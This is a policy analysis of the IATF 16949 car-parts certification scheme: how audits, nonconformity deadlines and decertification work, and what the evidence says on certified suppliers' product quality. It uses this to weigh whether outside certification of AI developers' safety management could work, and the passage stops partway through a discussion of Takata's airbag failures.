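# Certifying AI developers' safety management: what the automotive supplier standard IATF 16949 suggests

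## Certifying an organisation's processes and approving its products

IATF 16949 is a quality management standard for companies that make car parts. Carmakers in Europe, North America and Asia routinely buy only from suppliers certified to it, according to DQS, a German firm that carries out the audits. To be certified, a supplier has an outside auditor examine how it runs its factory, and it repeats the audit every year to stay certified. VDA QMC, the quality arm of the German car industry association, counts more than 106,000 certificates on its page *The International Automotive Task Force (IATF)*.

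AI developers, the companies that train AI models, also have internal processes that affect whether their products are safe. These processes determine which dangers to test for, who reads the results and who can hold back a release. Could outside certification of a developer's safety management do for AI what supplier certificates do for cars?

Some people in AI governance already want something similar. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper about the most capable general-purpose models, argues that outside auditors with deep access to non-public information should verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their "systems and practices" against standards. This appeals partly because governments would not have to supply all the technical expertise. But auditing a developer's practices is different from auditing its systems, which are the products it sells. The car industry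 examines the two separately, so anyone drawing on its example has to specify which kind of audit they mean.

### Management systems, audits and certificates

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, procedures, records and reviews by which an organisation controls its work. In a factory, for example, it covers who may change a machine's settings, how often staff calibrate gauges, where a bad batch goes and who must find out why it was bad. ISO 9001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets general requirements for quality management systems, which hospitals can use as well as factories. IATF 16949 adds requirements for manufacturers of car parts.

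ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, defines an audit as a process for obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils specified requirements. Someone has to set the requirements for the system before the audit starts, or the auditor would not know what information to collect.

In the vocabulary, a company's audit of itself is a first-party activity. An audit by its customer, such as a carmaker considering a large order, is second-party. A third-party auditor is independent of the company and has no interest as a user in its products. These labels depend on control and interest, not on who employs the auditor. A consultant who runs a supplier's internal audits is therefore doing first-party work, and an inspection firm that a carmaker sends to a supplier is doing second-party work.

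Certification, in the strict sense, is done only by a third party. An outside company, called a certification body, audits an organisation against a standard and, if satisfied, issues a certificate, which ISO describes as written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not certify organisations itself. A certificate covers a stated scope, such as one plant, and its assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee. It stays valid only while the certification body keeps checking the company through repeat visits, called surveillance audits. If the certification body finds that the company no longer meets the requirements, it can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

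Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher body that a certification body is competent and impartial. It is optional for most standards, and ISO advises buyers that an unaccredited certification body is not necessarily a bad one. The car industry is stricter. Only certification bodies recognised by the International Automotive Task Force (IATF), the group of carmakers and trade associations that owns the scheme, may issue its certificates. VDA QMC counts 41 such bodies. The IATF's oversight offices also send witness auditors to observe the certification bodies' auditors during audits.

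### A brake hose and the plant that makes it

A brake hose is the short flexible pipe that carries fluid pressure to a car's brakes. The US safety standard for brake hoses is FMVSS 106. *Laboratory Test Procedure for FMVSS 106 Brake Hoses* (2008), published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, sets out how its contract laboratories test samples. In one test, the technician fills a hose with fluid and hangs it in an oven at 295°F (146°C). A machine raises the pressure to 1,600 psi, holds it for a minute, then drops it to zero for a minute. It runs 150 of these cycles, which takes about five hours. The hose then cools for 45 minutes before a burst test at 5,000 psi. Another sample spends 24 hours in salt spray. A third spends 70 hours bent round a cylinder in air containing ozone, and someone then checks it for cracks under magnification.

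The laboratory does not need to know anything about the factory. FMVSS 106 consists largely of tests that the finished hose has to pass. It does not even specify the hose's materials or construction, as Know Your Parts' parts-trade guide *Brake Hose Inspection and Replacement* notes.

An auditor at the plant, by contrast, could complete the audit without burst-testing any hoses. According to DQS's account of the standard, the auditor would look at control plans for each stage of production, how workers verify a machine's set-up before a job, the calibration of measuring equipment, traceability, rework, and whether the company's internal audits cover every shift. In a hose plant, that might mean asking for the calibration records of the press that crimps the metal fittings on, and asking the night shift what they do when the press drifts. If the answers are satisfactory, the plant gets a certificate,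 which does not list a burst pressure.

The organisations behind these certificates acknowledge their limits. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by IAF and ISO on what buyers may conclude from a certificate, describes ISO 9001 as a set of requirements for a quality management system, "not for its products". (The IAF was the international association of accreditation bodies, and has since merged into a successor.) Customers may expect a certified organisation to provide products that consistently meet requirements, but they may not conclude that every product will conform, is superior or carries any certification of its own. The statement dates from 2009, and IAF (2019) replaced it with a document about management system certificates in general. Franceschini, Galetto and colleagues (2011), in *ISO/TS 16949*, go further about the car industry's version,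 writing that the certificate does not guarantee any quality in the end product and shows only that the supplier applies formalised processes.

The hose itself is approved separately. In the US, the manufacturer certifies that its hose meets every applicable safety standard and, as NHTSA explains, marks it "DOT" to show this. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, this is a declaration rather than a certification, because the company is vouching for its own product. Carmakers also want evidence about each new or changed part before they accept it, a step the industry calls production part approval.

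The plant needs auditing even though the tests on the hose are severe, because several of those tests destroy the hose. A manufacturer cannot sell a hose it has burst, so the hoses on the road have never been through the destructive tests. Whether they match the samples that passed depends on the plant's ability to keep making the same hose, and the plant audit assesses that ability.

### How the car industry arrived at one standard

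By the mid-1980s suppliers faced many different national and customer-specific rules, as Franceschini and colleagues recount, and the problem got worse in the following decade. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler had QS-9000, German carmakers had VDA 6.1, the French had EAQF and the Italians had AVSQ. Omnex, a consultancy, names these four standards as the material for a common text. Carmakers and their trade associations set up the IATF in 1996 to produce that text, and ISO/TS 16949 came out in 1999. The carmakers in the group then adopted a joint policy of requiring it from their suppliers, which largely explains why the standard spread so far even though no law imposes it. In 2016 the IATF replaced it with IATF 16949. This was no longer an ISO standard, as BSI (2016), the British standards body, noted on the day of publication, and suppliers had to use it together with ISO 9001, as a supplement.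 A supplier that fails to meet ISO 9001 therefore cannot get the automotive certificate either.

At the end of 2008 there were a little over 39,000 certificates. Franceschini and colleagues fitted a growth curve to the number and expected it to level off at around 43,000. It is now more than twice that. The scheme is still changing. The Chinese carmakers BYD and Chery joined the IATF in 2026, according to IATF Global Oversight's *Latest News* (2026). ISO published a new edition of ISO 9001 that September, and Global ACI, the IAF's successor, has set a three-year transition. A second edition of IATF 16949 should follow in mid-2027, and IATF France's *New IATF Stakeholder Communiqué* (2026) lists the quality of embedded software among its five priorities.

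### What an AI developer produces

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to user input. A program sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly so that the model does better on examples or earns higher scores. Each execution of this computation is called a training run. The first and largest run can use thousands of chips for weeks or months. Shorter runs, called fine-tuning, then adjust the weights further so that the model follows instructions, declines certain requests or gets better at a skill such as programming. A developer can continue fine-tuning a model long after its first release.

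A model version is a particular set of weights that the developer has fixed and put into use, usually under a name and number. Every copy of a version has the same weights, whereas no two brake hoses are exactly alike. Further training produces the next version, which may behave differently in ways nobody chose. Model evaluation means testing a particular model's capabilities, its behaviour or the safeguards around it. Evaluators might count how many programming tasks the model completes, or try to persuade it to help with a cyberattack. These tests are AI's closest equivalent to the oven and the burst test, and a certificate for the developer would correspond to the hose plant's certificate.

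### The argument from cars to AI

The case for copying the car industry is an argument by analogy. Carmakers trust a supplier's parts partly because the supplier's management system is certified. AI developers have, or could set up, processes for managing safety, and an outside body could audit those too. A certificate on a developer's safety management should then give customers, governments and the public a reason to trust its models. This conclusion follows only if five things are true.

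1. A certificate shows that a company follows its processes, and following them improves its products. There are really two claims here. One is that an auditor on a short visit can tell a plant that works the way its paperwork describes from a plant that tidied up for the occasion. The other is that working that way leads to fewer bad hoses than the plant would otherwise make. For a developer, the improvement would have to show up as models that do less harm.

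2. A shared standard exists that demands the right things. Suppliers once had four national standards and now have one, with requirements specific enough for an auditor to check. An AI equivalent would have to cover the dangers that matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* names harmful failures such as false medical information, malicious use of a model for cyberattacks, and theft of or tampering with sensitive data. One candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems.

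3. The outputs of a controlled process are alike enough for evidence about the process to stand in for evidence about the product. With the same rubber, the same press and the same settings, tomorrow's hose should be about as strong as today's. The corresponding claim for AI is that when a developer runs its training and testing in a controlled way, knowing this tells an outsider a good deal about how safe the next model will be, before anyone has tested that model.

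4. Someone catches the changes that happen between audits. The auditor sees the plant about once a year. In the meantime the plant may switch to another rubber compound or move the crimping press to a different building, and the certificate on the wall looks the same as before. A developer may start a new training run, fine-tune a model already in use or loosen a safeguard, and the argument requires that a change of this kind comes to the attention of somebody who can judge whether the old evidence still applies.

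5. Someone can and will penalise a company that loses its certificate. A parts supplier without one has very little access to the automotive market, because its customers are the people who asked for the certificate in the first place. A developer would need to face a customer, an insurer or a government with a comparable hold over it, and one prepared to use that hold even when the model in question is the one everybody wants.

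## How an automotive supplier earns, keeps and loses an IATF 16949 certificate

Suppose the brake hose plant has no certificate yet and wants to supply a carmaker that requires one. IATF 16949 contains the requirements for the plant. Certification bodies must follow a companion document, the IATF Rules, which sets how long an audit lasts, how often the auditors return, how quickly a plant must respond to their findings and when it loses its certificate. The sixth edition of the Rules took effect on 1 January 2025, and the IATF amends it often. VDA QMC's *SIs for the IATF Rules* lists 27 numbered interpretations, the newest in force since July 2026.

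Applying the scheme to AI developers would mean copying the Rules as much as the standard, because a certificate is worth little unless auditors see the right things and the faults they find have consequences.

### One certificate for each factory

Only a production site can hold the certificate, according to VDA QMC's *FAQs on the IATF Certification Scheme*. The site must make vehicle parts or accessories to a customer's specification, including items such as jacks, floor mats and the owner's manual. Each site needs its own certificate, so a company with five hose plants needs five. NSF, a certification body, describes the main exception in its guide *IATF Rule 6th Edition*. A second site can come under the main plant's certificate if it belongs to the same legal entity, uses the same management system, exists only to support the main plant or receive support from it, and lies within 10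 miles and an hour's drive. Companies that run all their plants on one centrally controlled system can get a reduction in audit time, which the sixth edition caps at 15%, down from a previous maximum of 40%.

Certifying each plant separately makes sense for hoses, because a bad hose usually results from a problem with the presses, gauges, supervisors or night shift. Each plant has its own, even if five plants share one manual. The auditors also examine offices that support a plant from elsewhere, such as a design centre or a purchasing department. Such an office can be listed on a plant's certificate but cannot have its own.

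This arrangement fits AI badly. A developer's closest equivalent to a production line is copying finished model weights onto more servers, and not much can go wrong there. The work that determines whether a model is safe, such as choosing training data, running evaluations and deciding on a release, looks more like what the Rules class as support. A certificate for developers would have to cover the company or its development process, and whoever wrote the scheme would need to define the boundaries of either one, for example when another firm owns the chips.

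### The three-year cycle

*Description of the Certification Procedure IATF 16949:2016* (2026), which the German certification body TÜV NORD gives to its clients, describes a process that begins with a two-part readiness review. In the first part, the auditors check that the plant is eligible and that its documents cover what the standard requires. In the second, they check on the shop floor whether the plant works as the documents describe. According to NSF, the review takes at least a day and a half, and the auditors must spend at least 30% of that time on the manufacturing process.

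The certification audit proper covers the plant's whole management system. It starts between 20 and 90 days after the review, according to *Impact on certification audits* by DNV, also a certification body, and a plant that is not ready by the 90th day must repeat the review. DNV adds that the Rules no longer permit pre-audits, so the plant cannot pay for a practice audit. The plant's quality consultants must stay off the site during the audit, and TÜV NORD ends the audit if one turns up.

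All shifts and all automotive manufacturing processes must be running as planned during the audit, and the certification body postpones the audit if the plant cannot arrange this. Auditors can read procedures at any time, but they can watch work such as crimping only while it is being done. They also need to see every shift because night workers may have learned the job from a different supervisor and may do it differently.

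The plant has surveillance audits 12 and 24 months after the certification audit, each up to three months early or late. If a surveillance audit is later than that, the certification body cancels the certificate. Together, the two audits cover the whole system again. The renewal audit is another full audit. The auditors must finish it within three years of the certification audit, and can come up to three months before that deadline.

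The leeway in scheduling surveillance audits means a plant could have one visit in month 9 and the next in month 27, leaving a year and a half with no auditor on site.

During such gaps the scheme relies on the plant, which must tell its certification body about anything imminent that might affect the management system. TÜV NORD's examples include a new owner, new top management, outsourcing, and moving a process to another building, any of which can lead to a special audit. A new rubber compound is not among the examples. The plant reports changes to the part itself to the customer, through part approval. A certification scheme without part approval could therefore miss a change of compound, the change that matters most to a hose.

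### What the auditors look at

The plant confirms the audit date at least 90 days ahead. At least 30 days before the audit, it sends the certification body its performance against its own targets since the last audit, its customers' scorecards, a summary of complaints, its internal audit results and the record of its management review, in which senior managers assess how well the system is working. It must also declare any help from consultants. If the plant considers the record of this review too confidential to send, it can keep it on site, but the auditors then add at least two hours before the opening meeting to read it there.

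A scorecard is a carmaker's running record of a supplier's performance. According to NSF's *An Overview of IAOB’s New Complaint Management System*, it mainly tracks whether parts meet their specifications and whether they arrive on time.

The auditors use all this to decide where to look. Brown (2025), in *The IATF 16949 Rules 6th Edition's Impact on Certification Compliance Auditing*, says they compare each process's results with its targets and concentrate on the processes that fall short. (Brown runs the automotive business at BSI, which sells these audits.) At the hose plant, the auditors might start from a customer's complaint about leaking fittings and ask for the record of the investigation. They could then check the control plan for the crimping press and go to the operator to see whether the plant has made the change it promised on the machine.

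Much of this evidence covers months of work, and some of it comes from the customer. This is probably the scheme's best protection against a plant that tidies up just before an audit. Last-minute preparation can't change a year of late deliveries recorded on a carmaker's scorecard.

Under the sixth edition, bad scores also lengthen the audit. According to Brown, if a supplier misses a quality or delivery target set by one of the IATF's carmakers, the certification body must add four to eight hours to examine the causes and what the supplier is doing about them. Earlier findings also add time, half an hour for each minor one and one to three hours for each major one.

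An auditor at an AI developer would similarly need a regular record of how its models behave in use, kept by someone other than the developer. Otherwise the auditor would have only the developer's own figures for deciding where to spend the extra hours.

### One major nonconformity, day by day

When a plant fails to meet a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity. Broadly, they grade it major if it casts doubt on whether the management system works, and minor otherwise.

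Suppose the hose plant's first surveillance audit ends with a closing meeting on 2 March. The control plan requires the operator at the crimping press to measure one fitting every hour. The auditors have found that the night shift fills in all the readings at the end of the shift without measuring anything, and they grade this as a major nonconformity.

By 17 March, 15 days later, the plant must send evidence that it has contained the problem, which means keeping doubtful products away from customers. It might hold back the hoses that the night shift made, measure their fittings and warn the carmaker about any it has already shipped. By the same date, it must also show that it has corrected the immediate fault by resuming the measurements.

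The 15-day response must also analyze the root cause and whether it affects other processes and products. Blaming careless operators will probably not be enough. Smithers' *Navigating IATF 16949*, a certification body's advice to suppliers, gives blaming human error as an example of an investigation that stops at the symptom. The root cause might be, for example, that the plant owns only one gauge and the day shift locks it away. The plant then needs a plan to remove the root cause and a way to tell whether the plan has worked.

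If the auditors reject the response, the plant has until 1 April, day 30, to submit an acceptable one. The fifth edition allowed more time, giving the plant 20 days for its first response and the certification body up to 90 days to rule on everything the plant had sent.

By 1 May, day 60, the plant must show that it has carried out the plan and that the fix works. A receipt for a second gauge would prove only that it carried out the plan. To show that the fix works, the plant might send several weeks of night-shift readings, together with a supervisor's independent measurements of the same fittings. If the certification body is not satisfied, the plant has until 31 May, day 90, to try again. An auditor must also return by that day for a special audit to check the fix on site. Plexus International's *IATF Rules 6th edition* (2024), a guide that the training company produced with the American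 trade association AIAG, labels this visit "one attempt". The certification body then completes its final technical review by 30 June, day 120.

Some fixes take longer, for instance when the plant has to order a new press. The certification body can then treat the finding as "100% resolved". The term is misleading, because a later special audit still has to confirm that the fix works. For a minor nonconformity, the plant has a single deadline of 60 days to submit all the evidence. NSF warns that a plant will lose its certificate if it misses its deadlines.

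Parts of this would be easier for an AI developer. If it learned that someone had skipped an evaluation before a release, it could switch off a model running on its own servers the same day, whereas the hose plant may have to trace hoses into finished cars. Proving that the fix works would be harder. A busy hose plant crimps many fittings in 60 days, and each one tests the new routine. A developer might release one model in that time, or none, so the auditor would have very little evidence.

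### Suspension and withdrawal

Another set of deadlines runs from the closing meeting on 2 March. If a surveillance, renewal or special audit finds nonconformities, the certification body has to decide within 15 days whether to suspend the certificate. The Rules call this the decertification process, although it can end without a suspension. If the certification body suspends the certificate, it holds a special audit by day 90 and reinstates or withdraws the certificate by day 120.

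A suspended certificate remains valid and is still recognised by the IATF, which is why VDA QMC's published totals include suspended certificates. A buyer who asked only whether the hose plant's certificate was valid would therefore be told that it was. This presumably protects carmakers as well as suppliers, since a carmaker that lost its only source of a brake hose overnight would have to stop its assembly line. Suspension was not rare when CQI, the British professional body, published *Standards and nonconformity in the automotive sector*, which reported that about 6% of the UK's 544 certified manufacturers, or some 33 plants, were suspended for major nonconformities.

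A suspended plant also cannot avoid the suspension by switching to a more lenient certification body. TÜV NORD's transfer conditions rule out suspended certificates, open findings and open complaints, and the new certification body must receive the audit reports from the previous three years.

The same design in AI would leave a developer's certificate valid for up to four months while the developer repaired its processes. That seems tolerable for a late internal audit, but if nobody had tested whether a new model could help with cyberattacks, someone would need a separate power to stop that model in the meantime.

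A plant can also face decertification without failing an audit. Any automotive customer or IATF oversight office can file a performance complaint through the IATF's online system, and the decertification process starts on the day the certification body receives it. In the American part of the scheme, filing is nearly automatic. Ford, General Motors and Stellantis rate their suppliers every month, green if they meet expectations and red if they don't. When a supplier's rating changes from green to red, the IATF's American oversight office, IAOB, files a complaint on the carmaker's behalf.

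IAOB's *Requirements for handling performance complaints submitted through the IATF Complaint Management System* (2026), a letter to the certification bodies it oversees, sets shorter deadlines for these cases than the Rules do. Certification bodies have 10 days instead of 15 to decide on suspension, 60 instead of 90 to hold the special audit, and 80 instead of 120 to reinstate or withdraw the certificate. They can decline to suspend if they have verified evidence that the site was not responsible, that the customer has rescinded the complaint, or that the customer accepts there is a real dispute about it. A repair plan approved by the carmaker is not enough to avoid suspension. The carmaker's quality staff may not lobby the certification body about the decision, but IAOB reviews the decision and can ask for a different one.

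At the special audit, IAOB wants the auditor to examine at least three corrective actions and to choose them by risk to the customer, not at the plant's suggestion. The auditor looks for the weakness in the management system that let the bad parts through, which may be in an area only distantly related to the parts in the complaint.

Under IAOB's *Transfer of Red Suppliers from IATF KPI Hub* (2024), the usual route to getting a certificate back required that the plant had carried out its plan effectively and that no further performance problems had come to light since the complaint. The 2026 letter drops the second condition, so a plant can get its certificate back while its customer still rates it red. This may be fair when the rating reflects hoses made before the repair. But a reinstated certificate then shows only that the plant has fixed its process, and a buyer would have to check the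 quality of its latest deliveries some other way.

A supplier that stays red for six months in a row and still has a valid certificate gets another special audit, and the certification body must withdraw the certificate if there have been more confirmed problems since the complaint. IAOB will pay for up to a week of coaching at a plant in danger of reaching this stage. NSF says some of its clients were red for more than nine months before turning green.

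After a withdrawal, the plant must remove every mention of IATF 16949 from its website and brochures. The larger consequence is lost business, and how much the plant loses depends on how firmly carmakers insist on the certificate.

### What auditors find, and why the rules became stricter

The most common major nonconformity is in problem solving. *Top 5 Major IATF 16949 Nonconformities*, a summary of IAOB's audit data by the certification body Amtivo, describes plants that closed problems without establishing the root cause or checking that the remedy worked. It separately lists a closely related failing, signing off corrective actions without verifying the result. Brown reports both among the top three findings worldwide for 2024.

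The other three findings concern how a plant sets up and controls production. Some plants had not worked out what could go wrong at each step, or had done so but never used the results in their controls. Others had control plans that did not match what workers did. Still others had not properly studied whether their gauges gave reliable readings. Amtivo attributes four of the five findings to documents that do not reflect practice and to people who had not been trained or held accountable.

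This gives some support to the first premise of the argument from cars to AI. Auditors find gaps between paperwork and practice often enough for such gaps to dominate the list. These figures don't show how many gaps auditors miss, or whether closing the ones they find leads to better parts.

The number of findings is also a poor guide to how well plants are doing. NSF's *IATF Transition and Industry Status Update* shows the average rising from 3.2 per audit in earlier years to 5.3 in 2017, when suppliers were moving to the new standard. Unfamiliar requirements or stricter auditors could explain the rise even if no plant got worse.

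The IATF tightened its rules partly because certification bodies were handling findings differently. According to Brown, the industry had long worried that plants were closing nonconformities late and inconsistently across the 38 certification bodies recognised at the time. If one plant can lose its certificate over a fault that another plant, with a different certification body, can leave uncorrected for months while staying certified, buyers cannot learn much from either certificate. The IATF responded with shorter deadlines, hours set aside for checking old findings and smaller discounts for large companies.

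It has not fully worked. In May 2026, sixteen months after the sixth edition took effect, IAOB wrote a letter responding to carmakers that were still unhappy with how long complaints took, how effective the process was and how consistent the certification decisions were, even though the certification bodies work from the same detailed rules and write up their findings in the same software. An AI scheme would start with far fewer companies to audit and no shared history of cases, so consistent judgements would probably be harder to get.

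### The size of the scheme and the next edition

NSF counted 68,355 certified sites in January 2018, and VDA QMC's *IATF 16949 certificates globally* gives 93,713 at the end of 2023. In March 2026, IATF (2026) put the figure at nearly 105,000 organisations in more than 100 countries. By mid-2026 the total had passed 106,000, and VDA QMC counted more than 3,800 auditors. That is about 28 certificates per auditor, and each certificate normally requires an audit every year.

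American and European carmakers began the IATF 16949 scheme, but most of its auditing now happens in China. China had 63,293 certificates on 23 April 2026, about 60% of the world total, according to VDA QMC's *Statistics and data on the IATF*. India came next with 7,820, followed by South Korea with 5,349, the United States with 3,699 and Germany with 2,681.

The IATF is working on the standard's second edition, due in mid-2027. It planned to draft the edition and collect outside comments during 2026, then validate and translate it in 2027, though it calls these dates indicative. Suppliers will have until the end of the ISO 9001 transition to switch, which is about September 2029 on the current three-year schedule.

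Three of the five priorities in the plan that IATF France published are mostly routine matters for the car industry: simpler wording, better control of suppliers further down the chain, and merging some of the many extra requirements that individual carmakers impose. The other two matter more for AI. One is the launch of new products and processes, which the IATF considers among the riskiest phases and wants suppliers to manage in a more structured way. An AI developer goes through that phase with every new model.

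The other is embedded software, the code that runs inside car parts. The IATF intends to apply its existing quality principles throughout the life of the software. Most of those principles were developed for parts like hoses, where the danger is that the thousandth one differs from the first. Copies of a program are identical, as are copies of an AI model version, so a fault in one is in all of them. An auditor therefore has to look at how the developers wrote, tested and changed the code.

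## Evidence on whether certified companies make better products

There is fairly good evidence that certified plants follow their own procedures more faithfully than uncertified ones. The evidence that they make better products is mixed, so a buyer who sees the certificate on the hose plant's wall can be less sure that its hoses are better. The evidence that certification causes the difference, and that other plants would make better hoses if they got certified, is weak.

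### Why careful plants confuse the comparison

Companies usually choose whether to seek a certificate, and the ones that do may have been better run to begin with.

Certified companies can have fewer defects than others even if certification prevents none, because careful companies have less to do to pass and so are more likely to seek it. Suppose 50 careful hose factories each make 1 bad hose in every 10,000, and 50 careless ones each make 5. If 40 careful factories and 10 careless ones get certified, and nothing changes at any of them, the certified factories average 1.8 bad hoses per 10,000 and the others average 4.2. Certification would then appear to cut defects by more than half.

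This might not matter to a carmaker choosing between two plants, because it only needs the certificate to point to the better one, and in this example it usually does. But if a government made certificates compulsory, hoses would be no safer, and the carmaker could no longer use certificates to tell plants apart, because all 100 would have them. Compulsory certification helps only if auditors turn careless plants away or get them to change. Certification is already close to compulsory in the car industry, because a supplier without a certificate can sell to so few carmakers.

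### Government inspections of medical-device plants

Good evidence about procedures comes from the medical device industry. Gray, Anand and Roth (2015), in *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance*, matched certified plants with uncertified ones that were similar on several observable factors, and followed the plants over time. (ISO 9000 is the family of standards that includes ISO 9001.) They judged each plant's compliance by its US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections. This is a much better measure than asking managers whether their certificate was worth the money, because the FDA doesn't issue the certificates and has no stake in them.

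Plants certified early in the standard's spread tended to comply significantly better than matched uncertified plants, but the gap was smaller for plants certified later. Compliance also deteriorated in the years after certification.

The difference between early and late plants is roughly what we would expect from the 100 hose plants. Early on, the plants that seek a certificate are mostly those that care about their processes. Later, customers start asking for it and every plant applies. Alternatively, certification bodies may have become less demanding as their business grew, or the uncertified plants may have caught up.

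Selection explains the decline less well, because a plant that had always been well run should have stayed well run after certification. The decline suggests that preparing for the audit improved these plants and that some of the improvement then wore off. But plants may also apply when they happen to be at their best and then drift back to normal. Matching can't rule this out because it accounts only for differences that researchers can observe, and a dataset may not record changes such as the arrival of an energetic new quality manager.

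Compliance fell even though ISO 9001 certificates come with repeated surveillance audits. The IATF's more demanding audits might slow the decline, but finding out would take a similar study of car parts plants.

The first AI developers to apply for certification would probably also be those already confident in their safety processes. An early comparison with other developers would therefore make the scheme look more effective than it is.

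FDA inspections are also a limited measure of product quality, because inspectors look at much the same things as a certification auditor, such as procedures, records and how the plant handles complaints. Gray and colleagues therefore have good evidence that certified plants, or at least those certified early, were more disciplined, but they did not measure whether fewer of their devices failed in patients.

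### Rejected deliveries at a shipyard

*ISO 9000 Impact on Product Quality in a Defense Procurement Environment* (Blessner, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2012) measures product quality directly, using an American military shipbuilder's records of its inspections of incoming goods, such as valves, pipes, paint and light fittings. The main comparison covers 46,541 deliveries from 791 suppliers between January 2008 and May 2010.

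The shipbuilder rejected 6.0% of deliveries from suppliers whose quality systems conformed to ISO 9001 and 4.0% of deliveries from the others. Some of these rejections were for faulty paperwork, but the conforming suppliers also had a higher rejection rate for faulty goods alone, at 2.2% compared with 1.5%.

The two groups of suppliers were selling different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that ISO 9001 lowers quality. When Blessner and colleagues looked only at part numbers that the shipbuilder had bought from both groups, the gap disappeared, and the shipbuilder accepted 95.8% of deliveries from each. That smaller comparison still covers 5,794 deliveries. The conforming suppliers seem to have been selling more of the parts that are hard to get right, which made ISO 9001 look worse than it was.

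The results also varied widely by product type. Conforming suppliers did significantly worse in eight of the 21 product groups and significantly better in four. The shipbuilder accepted 84.6% of valve deliveries from conforming suppliers and 93.3% from other suppliers, but for weapons and ammunition it accepted 98.2% from conforming suppliers and 73.9% from others. A study of only one product group could therefore have found that conforming suppliers did better, worse or not significantly differently.

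The shipyard data are a poor test of outside auditing because a supplier could count as conforming based on its own assessment, without a certificate. Many of the other suppliers followed older military quality standards, so the study often compared one quality system with another. Blessner and colleagues also had to exclude deliveries that had received little or no inspection, in some cases because the supplier had already done an equivalent check. From the percentages they give, this removed about three-quarters of the deliveries from suppliers without ISO 9001 and slightly under half of those from suppliers with it. The remaining deliveries may not be typical of either group.

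Even so, the inspection results for 46,541 deliveries are hard to reconcile with the idea that insisting on ISO 9001 reliably gets a buyer better goods. Blessner and colleagues advise buyers to be cautious about expecting better goods, and note that buyers may pay more because conforming to the standard costs the supplier money.

### Companies that prosper, and companies that only hold the certificate

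Certification seems to go with business success. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) found, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California, that those adopting ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Better products could explain this, but so could the certificate's value in winning orders, which is the main reason a parts supplier wants one. A plant that gained new customers because it could finally bid for their contracts would survive longer even if its products stayed the same.

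Another difficulty is that companies with the same certificate may be doing very different things. One plant might use its control plans every day, while another updates them the month before an audit. Aravind and Christmann studied this in 2011 for ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management systems. Ferron Vilchez (2016) reports that they found no significant difference in environmental performance between adopters that had put little time or money into maintaining their systems and firms that had never adopted the standard.

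Differences in how companies use a standard could explain some of the disagreement between studies. If half of the certified companies follow the standard and the other half only hold the certificate, the average effect will look small even if the standard works well for the companies that follow it. Auditors are supposed to tell the two groups apart. If both pass, buyers can't tell from the certificate which companies follow the standard, so the problem lies at least as much in the audit as in the standard.

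A developer that holds only the certificate might have a written policy on evaluating new models and a committee that meets every quarter, while the people training the models decide what to release without consulting either. An auditor would need to trace a few release decisions to notice this.

### The automotive standard itself

There is little direct evidence on the car industry's own standard. *The impact of ISO/TS 16949 on automotive industries and created organizational capabilities* (Ostadi, Aghdasi and Baradaran Kazemzadeh) ranks the benefits of adopting IATF 16949's predecessor by importance. This ranking can help a company decide what to aim for, but it doesn't show whether certified plants ship fewer bad parts.

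Research on ISO 9001 has often had the same weakness. According to Blessner and colleagues, most published studies rely on interviews and surveys about perceived benefits. Managers who spent a year preparing for an audit and recommended it to their board may be biased toward reporting that it helped. Blessner and colleagues report that one group of researchers found certification strongly correlated with all eight quality factors it examined, and that a second group tried to confirm this and reached the opposite conclusion. They also cite a study of Australian companies in which those that had sought certification for internal reasons, such as improving their own operations, were more likely to perceive benefits.

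Data on defect, warranty or recall rates at particular suppliers before and after certification would be more useful, but little is public. The carmakers could produce it, because their scorecards already record faulty parts and the IATF knows when each plant was certified. Comparing certified and uncertified suppliers would now be difficult because so few uncertified ones remain. But researchers could follow plants that lost a certificate, or compare deliveries before and after the stricter Rules took effect in January 2025.

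Whoever starts a scheme for AI developers could avoid this gap by recording incidents the same way at every developer, beginning a year or two before the first certificate. The numbers would be small, so only a large effect would stand out, but this would still be better than trying to work out decades later whether the scheme had helped.

### Takata's airbag inflators

The Japanese company Takata was one of the three largest airbag makers in the world. An airbag inflator is a steel canister of propellant, which burns to produce the gas that fills the bag. In some of Takata's inflators, the propellant burned too fast and burst the canister, throwing pieces of metal at the people in the car. *Takata airbag death added to global tally six years after it happened* (Davies) reports 28 deaths in the United States and at least 40 worldwide.

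Several of the faults were the kind that a quality management system is meant to prevent. The Senate Commerce Committee minority staff's *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015) draws on press reports and more than 13,000 company documents. At the plant in Moses Lake, Washington, the press that formed propellant into wafers had a function that automatically rejected any that were not compressed enough. The operator had turned this function off, so poorly compressed wafers may have gone into inflators between April 2000 and September 2002. At the plant in Monclova, Mexico, propellant may have been exposed to moisture for about a year from October 2001.

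Poor records then made the faults harder to contain. In June 2014 Takata told carmakers that some of its traceability records were incomplete and that it could not be certain which batches of propellant had gone into which inflators. Several carmakers had to widen their recalls as a result. Honda had a similar problem with its own records in 2011, when it could not account for about 2,400 replacement inflators and recalled 833,277 vehicles to be sure of finding them.

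There is no firm evidence that these Takata plants held ISO/TS 16949 certificates when the faults occurred, so the case can't count for or against the scheme's record. They plausibly did in the later years, since Takata supplied BMW, Ford and General Motors, which all came to require the certificate. But in 2000 the standard was only a year old, and an American plant might have been certified to the older QS-9000 or not certified at all. Takata is more useful as an example of what an auditor would have had to notice.

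An auditor could have found the disabled reject function by comparing the press's settings with the control plan. The fault lasted 29 months, long enough for two or three annual audits. But the auditor would have had to pick that press out of everything in the plant and check its settings as well as its paperwork.

Takata's own safety audits show other difficulties an auditor would have faced. According to emails that Senate staff reviewed, the company stopped its global safety audits from 2009 to 2011 for financial reasons. Before the global safety director visited the Monclova plant in May 2011, a coordinator told employees to close overdue items from earlier audits that week "without fail", and the plant ran its own check the day before the director arrived. The director still found propellant on the assembly line floor and material from 2007 in an area meant for 24-hour storage.

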